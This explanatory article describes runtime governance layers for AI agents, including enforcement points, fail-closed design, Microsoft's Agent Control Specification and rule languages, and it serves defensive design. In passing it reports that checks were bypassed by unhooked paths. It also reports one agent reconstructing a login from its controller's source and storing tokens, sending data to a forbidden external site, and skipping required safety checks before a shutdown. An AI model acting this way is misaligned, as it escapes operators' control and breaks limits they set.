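# Governance Layers for AI Agents: Fail-Closed Design, Rollback and Explanation of Decisions

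## What a governance layer for AI agents is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions until it finishes a task. Companies connect agents to systems where mistakes cost money, such as order databases, payment accounts and mailboxes. A governance layer is software that sits between the agent and those systems. It checks each action the agent proposes against the organisation's rules, releases or blocks it, keeps a record and helps staff reverse mistaken actions. The layer works outside the agent's own reasoning, and its makers usually want it to work with whatever software the agent runs on. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026), which announced an open-source package of this kind, compares the part that checks actions to the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls what every other program can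 access.

### One refund, from message to payment

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen goods and has a support agent with four tools, which are functions the model can request and the shop's software can run. `read_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` sends money back, `send_email` writes to a customer and `delete_record` removes an entry from the customer database. The model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The agent framework, the library that runs the loop and passes requests to the tools, is Anthropic's Agent SDK. Refunds go through a payment company that accepts them from any program presenting the shop's secret key. This key, the credential, sits on the shop's server and works for any order and any amount.

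A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the $80 back. The framework sends the message to the model with the shop's written instructions (the prompt) and a description of the four tools. The model responds with a request to run `read_order` on order 4417. The framework runs it and adds the result to the conversation: one kettle, $80, delivered six days ago, paid by card. The model then requests `issue_refund` with two named arguments, order 4417 and amount 80. A structured request like this is called a tool call. The `issue_refund` function fetches the key and contacts the payment company, which refunds the money. The model receives the result, calls `send_email` to confirm the refund, and stops.

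Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the SDK, in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives results and repeats. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the ordered list of steps an execution path and stress that the same agent may take a different path each time it does the same task. With the next cracked kettle, the agent might ask for a photograph first, or it might issue the refund without reading the order.

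What makes governance possible is the gap between the tool call and the payment. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The application's code runs the function, and the model sees only the tool's description and its result, so it never handles the key. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the same division of labour and happens to list refunds for lost orders among its examples. For a moment, then, the refund exists as a proposal, with a name and arguments, inside code that the shop controls. (There is an exception. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and those have usually finished by the time the shop's software hears of them.)

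Without a governance layer, the only checks on an agent's action are those built into the tool it calls, and there may be few. The refund tool in the test environment of *trajectory-judge* (2026) confirms that the order exists, that it has no earlier refund, and that the amount is positive and within the order total. It does not check whether the customer is eligible for a refund. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the small model GPT-4o mini on an airline-booking benchmark whose tools run any well-formed call. In 78% of the failures observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error. These tasks would have looked complete to someone reading the transcript.

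### Where the layer stands

The governance layer sits between the model's call and the function that carries it out. Suppose the shop allows the agent to refund up to $100 on an order delivered in the past 30 days, and requires a person to approve anything larger. When the model produces its `issue_refund` call, an enforcement point in the software holds the call before the function runs. It passes the details to a decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns a verdict: allow, deny, change the action, or escalate to a person. The enforcement point then acts on the verdict, letting the kettle refund through but holding a $1,200 refund for a member of staff to review.

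These two terms come from ordinary access control. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions and a policy enforcement point as the component that carries them out. An enforcement point has to sit wherever actions pass, so a company with five agents on three frameworks needs several, but they can all query one decision point. If the shop lowers its limit to $50, it edits one rule. Separating them also adds a dependency, because the enforcement point has to do something sensible when the decision point fails to respond.

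A governance layer needs more than a decision point. Microsoft, in announcing its Agent Control Specification (a portable format for connecting rules to agents), notes that mature general-purpose rule engines have no model of an agent's loop, so they don't determine when to run a check, what facts to collect for it or how to enforce the result. A check also does little good if the agent can skip it. If the shop had given the agent a fifth tool, `check_policy`, and told it to call that tool before each refund, the agent could still have skipped the call. Kaptein and colleagues call this kind of compliance "voluntary" and reserve "enforced" for arrangements in which every proposed action must pass through the rules before it runs.

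### Why an instruction in the prompt blocks nothing

The simplest control is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $100 without approval." This makes the model less likely to propose a larger refund without approval. But if the model still calls the refund tool for $1,200, the framework will run the call, because nothing between the tool call and the payment company checks the call against the prompt. Microsoft adds that the model receives the instruction in the same text as customer messages and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written.

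*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to put a company's policy in the agent's prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 was given requests designed to make it break a company rule with a tool it had permission to use, for example by making a transfer above a limit. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a violating call in 98.5% of these episodes. With the policy, the figure fell to 14.8%, and the agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. A shop should include these few lines of text, but they still leave roughly one violation in every seven attempts.

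An outside check can bring that number to zero for a rule that code can express. Code that compares 1,200 with 100 gives the same result however persuasive the customer is. But a check that can block an agent's actions may still misjudge them. The guards that Shang and colleagues tested were themselves language models reading the policy, and one specialised guard let violations through in 32.5% of episodes when it screened proposals from an agent that had not seen the policy. Their own trained guard reduced this to 8.2%. They recommend it for policies that nobody has translated into code, and note that complete executable checks can be used directly where they exist.

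A refund experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a hard limit can restrict what an agent is able to do without ensuring that it behaves well. An operator asked for an immediate $1,200 refund, which the agent should have escalated. When the refund tool had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. With a $500 ceiling enforced outside the model, no refund above $500 went through in 60 trials, although only one attempt ran into the ceiling. In nine of those trials, however, the agent issued a $500 partial refund that the customer had not agreed to, and no rule forbade this. A team of several agents with no enforced ceiling handled the request properly more often than the agent with the ceiling (57 of 60 trials, against 48).

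Another reason to put the check outside the model is that the model may lack the facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an assistant that is asked to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer and does so, with no sign that one file in it is restricted to HR and management. Across five models, agents broke policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. Even an obedient agent can't follow a restriction it can't see, but a decision point can look it up, just as the shop's could look up a fraud flag that `read_order` does not return.

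### The security ideas behind the design

Little of this is new. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers shared by people with different security clearances. Keeping outsiders out was not enough, because a malicious user might already have legitimate access. An agent poses a similar problem, whether or not it is malicious, because it needs access to do its job and its owner cannot vouch for every request it makes. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

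Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a monitor offers no protection if its subjects can alter it. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. A Honeywell system of the day failed the second and third requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that confinement while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

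For the shop, tamper-proof means the agent cannot edit the file holding the $100 limit. Always invoked means the agent has no other route to the payment company, such as a command line on the server where the key is stored. The size requirement favours a short comparison in code over a language model acting as judge, because nobody can test a language model exhaustively.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, two of which apply directly to governance layers. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. An approval that the shop stored on Monday may no longer be valid if a manager lowered the limit on Tuesday. Fail-safe defaults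 means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted, so that a mistake tends to block an action, which people notice quickly. If the shop misspells `issue_refund` in a list of allowed tools, refunds stop and customers soon complain, whereas misspelling `delete_record` in a list of forbidden tools lets deletions through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the principles had become standard security practice, but simplicity and complete mediation had not. Those two are close to Anderson's requirements on size and coverage. Agents make coverage even harder. *Tether* (2026) points out that existing monitors for agents assume structured calls with known meanings, which fails when an agent types commands into a terminal. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the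 host machine, because a monitor placed at the tools detects only the actions an agent declares. The shop's agent is close to the easiest case, since it has four named tools and no terminal.

### Fail-closed, fail-open and default deny

A layer is fail-closed if it refuses an action whenever it cannot establish that the rules permit it. If the decision point crashes while the $80 refund is waiting, the customer gets no money until someone repairs the fault or approves the refund by hand.

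A layer is fail-open if it lets an action proceed when a check hits an error, times out or is missing. After the same crash, a fail-open layer lets the $80 refund through, and it would also let through a refund of $1,200.

Default deny means refusing any action that no rule expressly allows, even when every check works. If the shop's only refund rule allows refunds to the card the customer paid with, the governance layer refuses a refund to a different card, even though no rule forbids it.

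Default deny deals with gaps in the rules, whereas the other two terms describe what happens when the machinery fails, so a layer can have default deny and still fail open. Reddy and colleagues built checks that neither deny by default nor fail closed. Any call that no check rejects goes ahead, and if a check crashes, the software logs the error and runs the call. They chose this so that bugs in the checks would not block legitimate work, which is reasonable in an experiment on task success but much less so for a tool that pays out money. However, as Kaptein and colleagues note, a layer that blocks every task allows no violations but also no useful work. Real products vary enough in how they respond to different faults that their behaviour needs checking version by version.

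### Three jobs that depend on one another

A governance layer enforces rules, supports rollback and explains decisions. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, or to an accepted equivalent, after an action. If the action can't be undone, the layer may offer compensation, which is an action that offsets the first, such as recharging a customer who was refunded by mistake. Explanation relies on the decision record, which stores the proposed action, the inputs, the rule applied and the result for a single verdict. Microsoft's toolkit includes parts for all three functions, and there are good reasons to build them together.

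Enforcement can rely on rollback, because rules can be looser where mistakes are easy to reverse. *Kairos* takes this furthest, with a monitor that holds back an action's effects while the agent carries on, then judges them at the point of release. A monitor that can withhold an effect and insert it later can enforce strictly more kinds of rule than one that can only allow an action or stop the run. Rollback also relies on enforcement, because a reversal such as recharging a customer is itself an action on a payment account and should pass through the enforcement point like any other. A layer can also enforce without rollback. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, an approved call uses up its quota even if the tool then fails and nobody knows the outcome.

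Both jobs need the record. Nobody can reverse the kettle refund without knowing which order it belonged to, how much was paid and whether the payment company confirmed it. Enforcement produces this record with little extra work. Kaptein and colleagues describe the audit trail as a by-product of checking each step, and argue that rules should always produce the same result from the same inputs so that an auditor can rerun them.

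Explanations also help the agent recover from a refusal. In a retail test that *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces, a customer returned a tablet bought with a gift card and asked for the $989.70 refund to go to a Mastercard, which the shop's policy did not allow. The check blocked the refund and returned its reason to the model, which corrected the payment method and finished the task. Such a reason explains why the check blocked the refund, but not why the model proposed it. To learn that, an investigator has to read the model's stated reasoning, the text in which it works out or explains what it is about to do.

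## Intercepting actions across different agent frameworks

The governance layer can hold a refund for checking in any of five places: in the framework's loop, at the tool function, on the connection to a tool server, at a service that holds the payment key, or in the operating system or network. A check closer to the model can draw on more information about what the agent is trying to do, but one closer to the payment company is harder to get around.

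### Callbacks and wrappers

Most frameworks let developers register callbacks, which are functions that the framework runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. A callback can receive the tool's name, its arguments and often the conversation so far, but only some frameworks let it stop the call. Microsoft's *Your agent's guardrails have a bypass* (August 2026) compares the main frameworks using their documentation and source code. LangChain's callback interface covers 20 kinds of event, but the framework discards whatever a callback returns, so a callback can't block anything. CrewAI's 78 event types and LlamaIndex's instrumentation also allow only observation. The OpenAI Agents SDK has guardrails that can block, but by default its input guardrails run at the same time as the first model call. Semantic Kernel's filters can also block, but one way of registering them doesn't guarantee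 their order, so text might be sent before the filter that removes card numbers has run.

Callbacks fail when there is a second way to reach the tool. Microsoft describes a support agent whose output check worked in live conversations. A batch job ran the same agent through an entry point that triggered no callbacks, so the check never ran there. (Another callback in the same example crashed, and the framework issued the refund anyway, which is a question of failure handling.)

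A wrapper is a function that takes the tool's place, checks the arguments and then calls the original. It works in any framework that runs the shop's own functions, and it would have caught the batch job as well. But it receives only the arguments unless the developer passes it more. The shop's wrapper would receive the agent's request to refund $80 on order 4417, but not the messages showing that the customer had been writing about a different order.

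Wrappers also protect only the tools that developers have wrapped. Microsoft found this gap in a demonstration banking agent. The agent's deposit service had a tested authorisation check, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called it. On 72 synthetic prompts, the agent broke the authorisation rule 8% of the time. A more defensive prompt reduced this to 6%, and one shared rule covering every service reduced it to zero.

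### A gateway for tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets agents find and use tools running in separate programs, called tool servers. When the agent's software connects to a server, the server sends a list of its tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, the agent's software sends the request, and the server runs the tool. Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that the protocol has no built-in step that checks whether an agent may make a given call.

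A gateway sits on the connection between the agent and its tool servers and receives every request and response, whichever framework the agent uses. It can also scan tool descriptions for instructions hidden by a malicious server, which the model might otherwise follow as if the developer had written them. Like a wrapper, the gateway doesn't receive the customer's message unless the agent's software sends it.

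An MCP gateway also misses every tool that doesn't use the protocol. The shop's four tools are ordinary functions in its own program, so the gateway would catch none of them until the shop moved them to a tool server. An agent could also bypass the gateway by connecting directly to the server. And a server may change after it is approved. Microsoft's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (August 2026), which describes running an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems, reports that a tool server could silently expand what it offered and that the protocol had no way to detect this.

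### Enforced and voluntary checks

Callbacks, wrappers and gateways can all be enforced checks in Kaptein and colleagues' sense, because the model can't skip them as it could a `check_policy` tool. But they still depend on the rest of the program. For example, the framework has to trigger the callback, and the developers have to route every tool through it. The shop therefore has to trust its own staff and suppliers, who may make mistakes but aren't trying to avoid the check.

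This changes when the agent can run code, because it may then reach systems by routes that the layer doesn't cover. If the check runs in the same environment as that code, the agent may also be able to read, alter or stop the check. This can happen without an attacker. In an early test of Microsoft's cloud agent, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of the software meant to control it, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use. More recently, the engineers found that an action they had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel, where the hooks didn't run.

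### A service that alone holds the credentials

Keeping the credentials outside the agent's environment makes such routes useless. This is safer than closing them one at a time, which is slow and can miss some. Suppose the shop moves its payment key from the agent's server to a small refund service that applies the $100 limit itself. Every refund must then go through that service, whether it started as a tool call, a batch job or code the agent wrote. If the agent contacts the payment company directly, the company rejects the request because the agent doesn't have the key.

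Microsoft rebuilt its cloud agent along these lines. The agent's code runs in a small virtual machine, where programs ask for credentials in the usual way but receive a placeholder. A proxy outside the machine checks each outgoing request and replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation, so a placeholder for pushing a change to one code repository won't work on another.

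The service receives the action the agent is requesting with the credential, but it may lack the information needed to tell whether the action is sensible. Microsoft had told its agent to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. On one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe and went ahead with the shutdown, which it had valid authority to do. A legitimate command may also return a password or other secret in its output. Microsoft was still piloting a filter for this in August 2026.

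The arrangement fails if the agent finds a stray copy of the key, such as one the shop left in an old configuration file. Installing a governance layer doesn't necessarily prevent this. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers a version of its Agent Governance Toolkit before 4.0, the toolkit does not track which keys and tokens an agent holds or withdraw them between tasks. An agent that received an email token for one job could still have it during the next.

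### The operating system and the network

The operating system can limit which files a program opens and which network connections it makes. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of such limits for agents, with a separate process boundary around code that the model writes. A firewall can limit connections across a whole network. These controls apply to every program in their path, including programs that nobody connected to the governance layer. The firewall vendor Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* turns an agent's rules into firewall rules. Aviatrix argues that this is needed because putting rules in code doesn't guarantee that every agent loads them.

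Microsoft's cloud agent had no tool for reading images, so when an alert included a screenshot, it sent the picture to a free text-recognition site on the public internet. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network let the request through. A network that blocks all unlisted destinations would have stopped it.

However, a firewall has little information about what a request means. A refund of $80 and a refund of $1,200 go to the same address, normally over an encrypted connection. Sites where a thief might send stolen data, such as GitHub, are often ones the agent needs for its work. The shop can best use the firewall to ensure that only the refund service can contact the payment company, and let that service enforce the $100 limit. The isolation can also fail. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the host's kernel.

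### The Agent Control Specification, step by step

In June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which standardises the exchange between an agent's software and its decision point. ACS became the rule-checking part of Microsoft's toolkit in version 5.0 of the toolkit. The details below apply to ACS version 0.3.1-beta, a public preview. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* defines the agent's own software, which it calls the host, as the enforcement point. ACS is only the decision point and does not block actions itself.

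A team starts by writing a manifest, a text file that names the rules, specifies when each one applies and lists the tools, with labels such as how confidential a tool's data may be. The manifest can also name classifiers, language models or web services that supply evidence before a rule runs. The team writes the rules in separate files, in a language such as Rego or Cedar.

The manifest attaches rules to any of eight intervention points in the agent's loop. The examples in the right-hand column are for the shop.

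| Intervention point | When the host calls ACS | What the shop might check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session begins | Whether this agent may handle refunds |
| `input` | When a message arrives | Card numbers in the customer's text |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives the conversation | Another customer's details |
| `post_model_call` | After the model responds, before the host acts | A request for an unknown tool |
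| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | The amount and order of a refund |
| `post_tool_call` | Before the tool's result goes back to the model | Internal fraud notes in an order |
| `output` | Before the final reply leaves | A promise the shop can't keep |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Refunds without a confirmation |

At each point the host sends ACS a snapshot, a structured description of the situation. ACS keeps no memory between calls that could affect a later verdict, so every snapshot has to include the facts a rule depends on, such as who the customer is, what the agent has already done or whether a manager has approved something. ACS picks out the part of the snapshot that the rule applies to, such as the refund's arguments, adds the tool's labels and any evidence, and runs the rule.

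The result is one of five verdicts, which Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) defines by what the host must do next. On allow, the host may proceed. On warn, it may proceed but records or displays a warning. On deny, it must block the action. On escalate, it must send the action to an approval system, or refuse it if there is none. On transform, it uses an altered version that ACS returns, such as an email with the card number removed. A verdict can also carry a reason code, a message and supporting evidence. The set of verdicts is not stable yet. Agent Hooks, a related contract that Microsoft published in August 2026, has only three, because it treats a warning as a kind of allow and an escalation as a deny that an approval can lift.

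Microsoft illustrates ACS with an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The manifest attaches one rule to `pre_tool_call`, specifies where in the snapshot ACS can find the tool's name and arguments, and lists a tool called `send_email`. A Python program and a JavaScript program running on Node.js, neither of which contains the rule, each load this manifest and submit the same snapshot, in which the agent is about to email an outside address. ACS returns deny both times.

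The example shows that the rule is portable, but it is unsurprising that the two programs agree, because both language packages load the same compiled core and evaluate the same rule files, and Microsoft wrote the two snapshots to match. In a real deployment, the snapshots would come from different frameworks.

### How independent of the framework the layer can be

Each framework therefore needs an adapter, code that catches the action, builds the snapshot and carries out the verdict. Microsoft supplies more than 20 for its toolkit, and mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft post on its architecture, says that adding one typically takes a few lines of configuration. Leaving something out of that configuration can change whom a rule covers. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an adapter for the Strands framework. The developer supplies a function that identifies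 the person making the request. If the developer leaves it out and sets no fixed identity, the adapter records every request as coming from an ordinary user called "anonymous". A rule that lets any user search orders would then match everyone, including people the shop has never identified.

Missing history causes similar errors. Suppose the shop's rule allows total refunds of up to $100 per order. The customer with the cracked kettle has already received $80 and asks for another $80 on the same order. If the adapter includes the first refund in the snapshot, the total is $160 and ACS returns deny. If the adapter sends only the current call, the total is $80 and ACS returns allow under the same rule.

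The adapter also has to translate verdicts. Strands Agents has five outcomes: proceed, deny, guide, confirm and transform. Confirm corresponds roughly to escalate in ACS. But ACS has no equivalent of guide, which cancels the call and gives the model feedback for another attempt, and Strands has no equivalent of warn. Google's *Agent hooks* describes another format, in which a separate script receives the call as text and prints its decision.

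Agent Hooks is Microsoft's attempt to standardise the adapters as well. It defines what each host must send and how it must carry out a verdict, and it comes with 47 scripted tests. A shared contract reduces the number of adapters needed to connect five control products to four frameworks from 20 to nine. In a demonstration, Microsoft ran one refund scenario on eight frameworks, including the Claude Agent SDK that the shop uses, and got the same 20 decisions from each. This is better evidence than the email example because eight integrations had to produce the right context, although Microsoft chose the scenario and wrote the demonstration.

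Microsoft calls Agent Hooks "a cooperative contract, not a security boundary." A faulty or hostile host can skip an intervention point or ignore a verdict, and the tests can't detect it. Frameworks may also have background paths that never reach `pre_tool_call`. Web search and other tools that run on the model provider's servers appear only at `post_model_call`. A company that moves its rules to a new framework should therefore test the new adapter with its own cases, including some that depend on earlier actions, and still keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

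### How much time the checks take

Microsoft says that evaluating the rules takes under 0.1 milliseconds, and that this is the full overhead for a single agent in a single program. When agents on different machines send each other messages, it expects roughly 5 to 50 milliseconds per governed message. Cryptographic checks and the network account for most of that time. Verifying a signature takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the first contact between two agents takes 10 to 50.

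These figures depend on how a company installs the layer. The first rule-checking software for Agent Hooks started a separate program for every decision, which took 26.8 milliseconds. Running the same rules inside the host's process took 0.32 milliseconds. The published figure for rule evaluation leaves out any time spent gathering facts. If the shop's rule needs a fraud flag from another database, or a language model's assessment of the customer's message, getting that information will probably take far longer than evaluating the rule.

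Chat software often streams a reply, displaying it word by word as the model produces it. A governance layer that must approve the whole reply first has to hold back the text until the model has finished, so the customer waits longer to see anything.

### The five-plane architecture

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, June 2026) proposes combining several of these interception points under one decision. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead, considering the agent's plan, the session so far and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. Four other planes, covering the network, identity, the endpoint (the machine on which the action runs) and data, carry out the decision with systems that companies already have.

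In the shop, the reasoning plane would apply the $100 rule to the kettle refund. The identity plane would issue a short-lived credential for that refund alone, and the network plane would open a connection to the payment company. The endpoint plane would confirm that the request came from an approved server, and the data plane would limit the agent to this customer's records. Tallam argues that none of these four systems can make the decision alone. Network controls lack information about the agent's plan. Identity systems can usually identify the agent making a request, but not everyone who passed authority to it. If each system decides separately, all four may approve an action that nobody had the authority to delegate.

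The architecture has seven intervention points, and ACS has eight. Both allow a check before a tool runs and another when the result comes back. Tallam adds a check on the whole plan before the first step, which could catch a harmful combination of steps that are each permitted. This check would be hard to add to the shop's agent, which makes one tool call after another and may not write a plan. Tallam acknowledges that, of the seven points, this one has the least explicit support in current software.

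The two designs differ most in how they handle memory. A rule such as "an agent that has read one customer's records may not read another's in the same session" requires a history. Tallam's reasoning plane keeps that history itself, and Tallam argues that feeding it into a decision point without memory harms both correctness and speed. ACS works this way. Microsoft left memory out of its toolkit's policy engine so that a company can run many copies without managing shared state. For the shop's short conversations, resending the history adds little overhead, and the greater danger is an adapter that omits part of it. A decision point with its own memory would have a record of the first $80 refund if that refund had passed through it, but the shop would then have to keep the memory consistent across copies and restarts.

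Tallam reports that the reasoning plane's decision took a few microseconds in an implementation of the decision code alone, whereas an agent's action typically takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds. The other planes are slower, taking tens of milliseconds to issue a credential and up to hundreds to run a live check of the machine. Tallam has not benchmarked the complete architecture with a live agent, and supports its safety properties with structural arguments rather than formal proofs.

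## How rules turn a proposed action into a verdict

### A rule about a single call

The shop's refund policy takes one sentence in English, but a decision point needs it in a form that it can evaluate. In Rego, one of the rule languages that ACS accepts, a simplified version of the $100 limit, the 30-day window and the approval of larger refunds looks like this:

```rego
package shop.refunds
import rego.v1

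default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount > 0
    input.amount <= 100
    input.days_since_delivery <= 30
}

decision := "escalate" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount > 100
}
```

Here `input` is the enforcement point's description of the proposed call. A block's outcome applies only if every line inside its braces is true. The kettle refund, $80 on an order delivered six days ago, meets all four conditions of the first block, so the verdict is allow. The verdict for a $1,200 refund is escalate. An $80 refund on an order delivered 45 days ago, or on one with no delivery date, matches neither block, so the default line applies and the verdict is deny. The English version doesn't cover small refunds on old orders, so the shop had to decide how to handle them when it wrote the code.

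Rule languages for agents differ in what a rule can test and what it can do in response. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one rule, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

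Microsoft's draft specification *Agent OS Policy Engine* (May 2026) has a simpler format in which each rule makes a single comparison, such as whether an amount is greater than 100. The shop couldn't write its policy as one rule in this format, because the policy depends on the tool, the amount and the delivery date together. A rule that tested only the amount would also apply to any other tool with an argument of that name. The shop could combine the three facts in ordinary code and have the rule test the result, but that would move most of the policy out of the file where an auditor would look for it.

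### When two rules disagree

Suppose the customer service manager writes a rule that allows refunds up to $100 and gives it priority 50. The fraud team writes another that denies refunds to flagged accounts and gives it priority 10. The customer with the cracked kettle has a flagged account, so both rules match. Under deny-overrides, any matching deny rule wins, so the customer gets no refund. Under highest-priority-first, the manager's rule wins and the refund goes through.

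Microsoft's draft requires every implementation to support four ways of settling such conflicts, and makes highest-priority-first the default.

| Strategy | Which rule wins | Verdict on the $80 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any deny | Deny |
| Allow-overrides | Any allow | Allow |
| Highest-priority-first | The rule with the highest number | Allow |
| Most-specific-wins | A rule for one agent beats a company-wide rule | Allow, if the manager's rule covers only the support agent and the fraud rule covers the company |

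Deny-overrides suits an organisation where several teams write rules, because adding a deny rule can only reduce what gets through. But it makes exceptions awkward. If the fraud team flags a good customer by mistake, adding an allow rule does not fix this, so someone has to change the deny rule or the flag. Priorities make exceptions easy, but anyone who can assign a high enough number can cancel another team's prohibition.

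The draft tries to prevent that. A company can keep general rules in one folder and more specific rules in subfolders, and a subfolder can't replace a deny from a folder above it. In Microsoft's example, the company denies deletions at priority 200, a subfolder tries to override this with an allow of the same name at priority 300, and the engine drops the allow. But this protection depends on matching names. Under the merging rules as written, the same allow with a new name would be kept and would win because of its higher priority. The draft also states that a deny from any source blocks the action, which contradicts that result, so two teams could implement the draft faithfully and get different verdicts. ACS attaches one policy to each intervention point and leaves the people writing that policy to settle conflicts between its rules.

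Simple rules also let software compare two versions of a policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a short policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. Its engine checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. Before a revision takes effect, a solver (a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions) searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds none, the revision is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the revision is an expansion and needs approval.

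If the shop lowered its refund limit from $100 to $50, the solver would find no newly allowed call, but if the shop raised the limit to $150, the solver would find that a $120 refund was newly allowed. The check works even when an attacker has manipulated the model that writes the revisions. A malicious email might cause that model to add permission to forward the user's inbox, but the solver would classify this as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions could refuse it.

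### Rules about the execution path

Some violations consist of several calls that are each acceptable. The shop lets its agent read orders and send emails. If a stranger asks about order 4420 and the agent reads the order and emails the customer's address to the stranger, both calls pass a rule that checks one call at a time. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit had this gap before version 4.0. An agent with permission to read a database and post on Slack could post the customer list to a public channel, and the toolkit would not connect the two actions. Rules about sequences catch only the sequences that someone thought of. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests a permission system for groups of agents, traced four of the system's failures to a missing rule about a pair of actions.

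Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for rules that take history into account. Each rule `j` is a function:

```text
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

- `A` is the agent, with its registered details, such as its owner, purpose and risk class.
- `P_i` is the path so far, a list of the completed steps `s_1` to `s_i`, each with its type, input and output.
- `s*` is the proposed action. It has a type and an input but no output, because it hasn't run.
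- `Σ` (sigma) is the information that the decision point keeps about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.
- The result is the probability that carrying out `s*` would violate rule `j`.

An ordinary permission list is a simple rule that returns 0 if the agent may use the tool and 1 if it may not, and ignores everything else. To protect order 4420, the shop needs a rule that returns 1 when `s*` is an email to someone other than the customer and `P_i` includes reading that customer's order. The shared information `Σ` matters when the problem isn't visible in any single path. At a bank, an agent that advises on a merger might hand a task to an agent that trades shares, although the bank is supposed to keep advising and trading separate. Most rules can be checked without rereading the whole path, because it is usually enough to track a few running values,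 such as the most sensitive data read so far and whether a person has given approval.

Most of the rules that Kaptein and colleagues describe return only 0 or 1, but two of their eight examples return fractions. The first applies when an action sends data outside the company. It divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the top of the scale. The second returns a value that rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. Suppose the shop rates order details 2 out of 5 for sensitivity and sets a maximum of 20 steps. The agent reads an order during its first five steps, then proposes sending an email to an outside address. The first rule returns 0.4 and the second returns 0.25.

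To combine them, Kaptein and colleagues compute a violation score for the step:

```text
v_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − π_j)
```

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the rules. Each term `1 − π_j` is the probability that the action does not violate rule `j`. Their product is meant to be the probability that it violates none of them, and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that it violates at least one. For the email, `v` = 1 − (0.6 × 0.75) = 0.55. The decision point compares the score with thresholds that the organisation sets, and allows, pauses or blocks the action. If the shop paused every action scoring above 0.5 for a person to review, the two rules together would hold the email, though neither would on its own.

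### Where the combined score goes wrong

Multiplying probabilities this way is correct only if the violations are independent. The two rules about the email might well overlap, because an agent that has strayed from its task may both take too many steps and send data where it shouldn't. The formula gives a probability of 0.55 for at least one violation, but the true figure would be 0.4 if every violation of the second rule were also a violation of the first, and 0.65 if the two never occurred together.

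The error can grow with the number of rules. Fifty rules that each return 0.02 give a score of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64, although each individual score is low. With a threshold of 0.5, thirty-five such rules would be enough to hold the action. If all fifty rules were responding to the same 2% risk, the true figure would be 0.02. Kaptein and colleagues write that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, but they acknowledge in their list of open problems that each added policy raises it and that many low scores could together block an action. They recommend running new rules in a mode that only records verdicts before allowing them to block actions.

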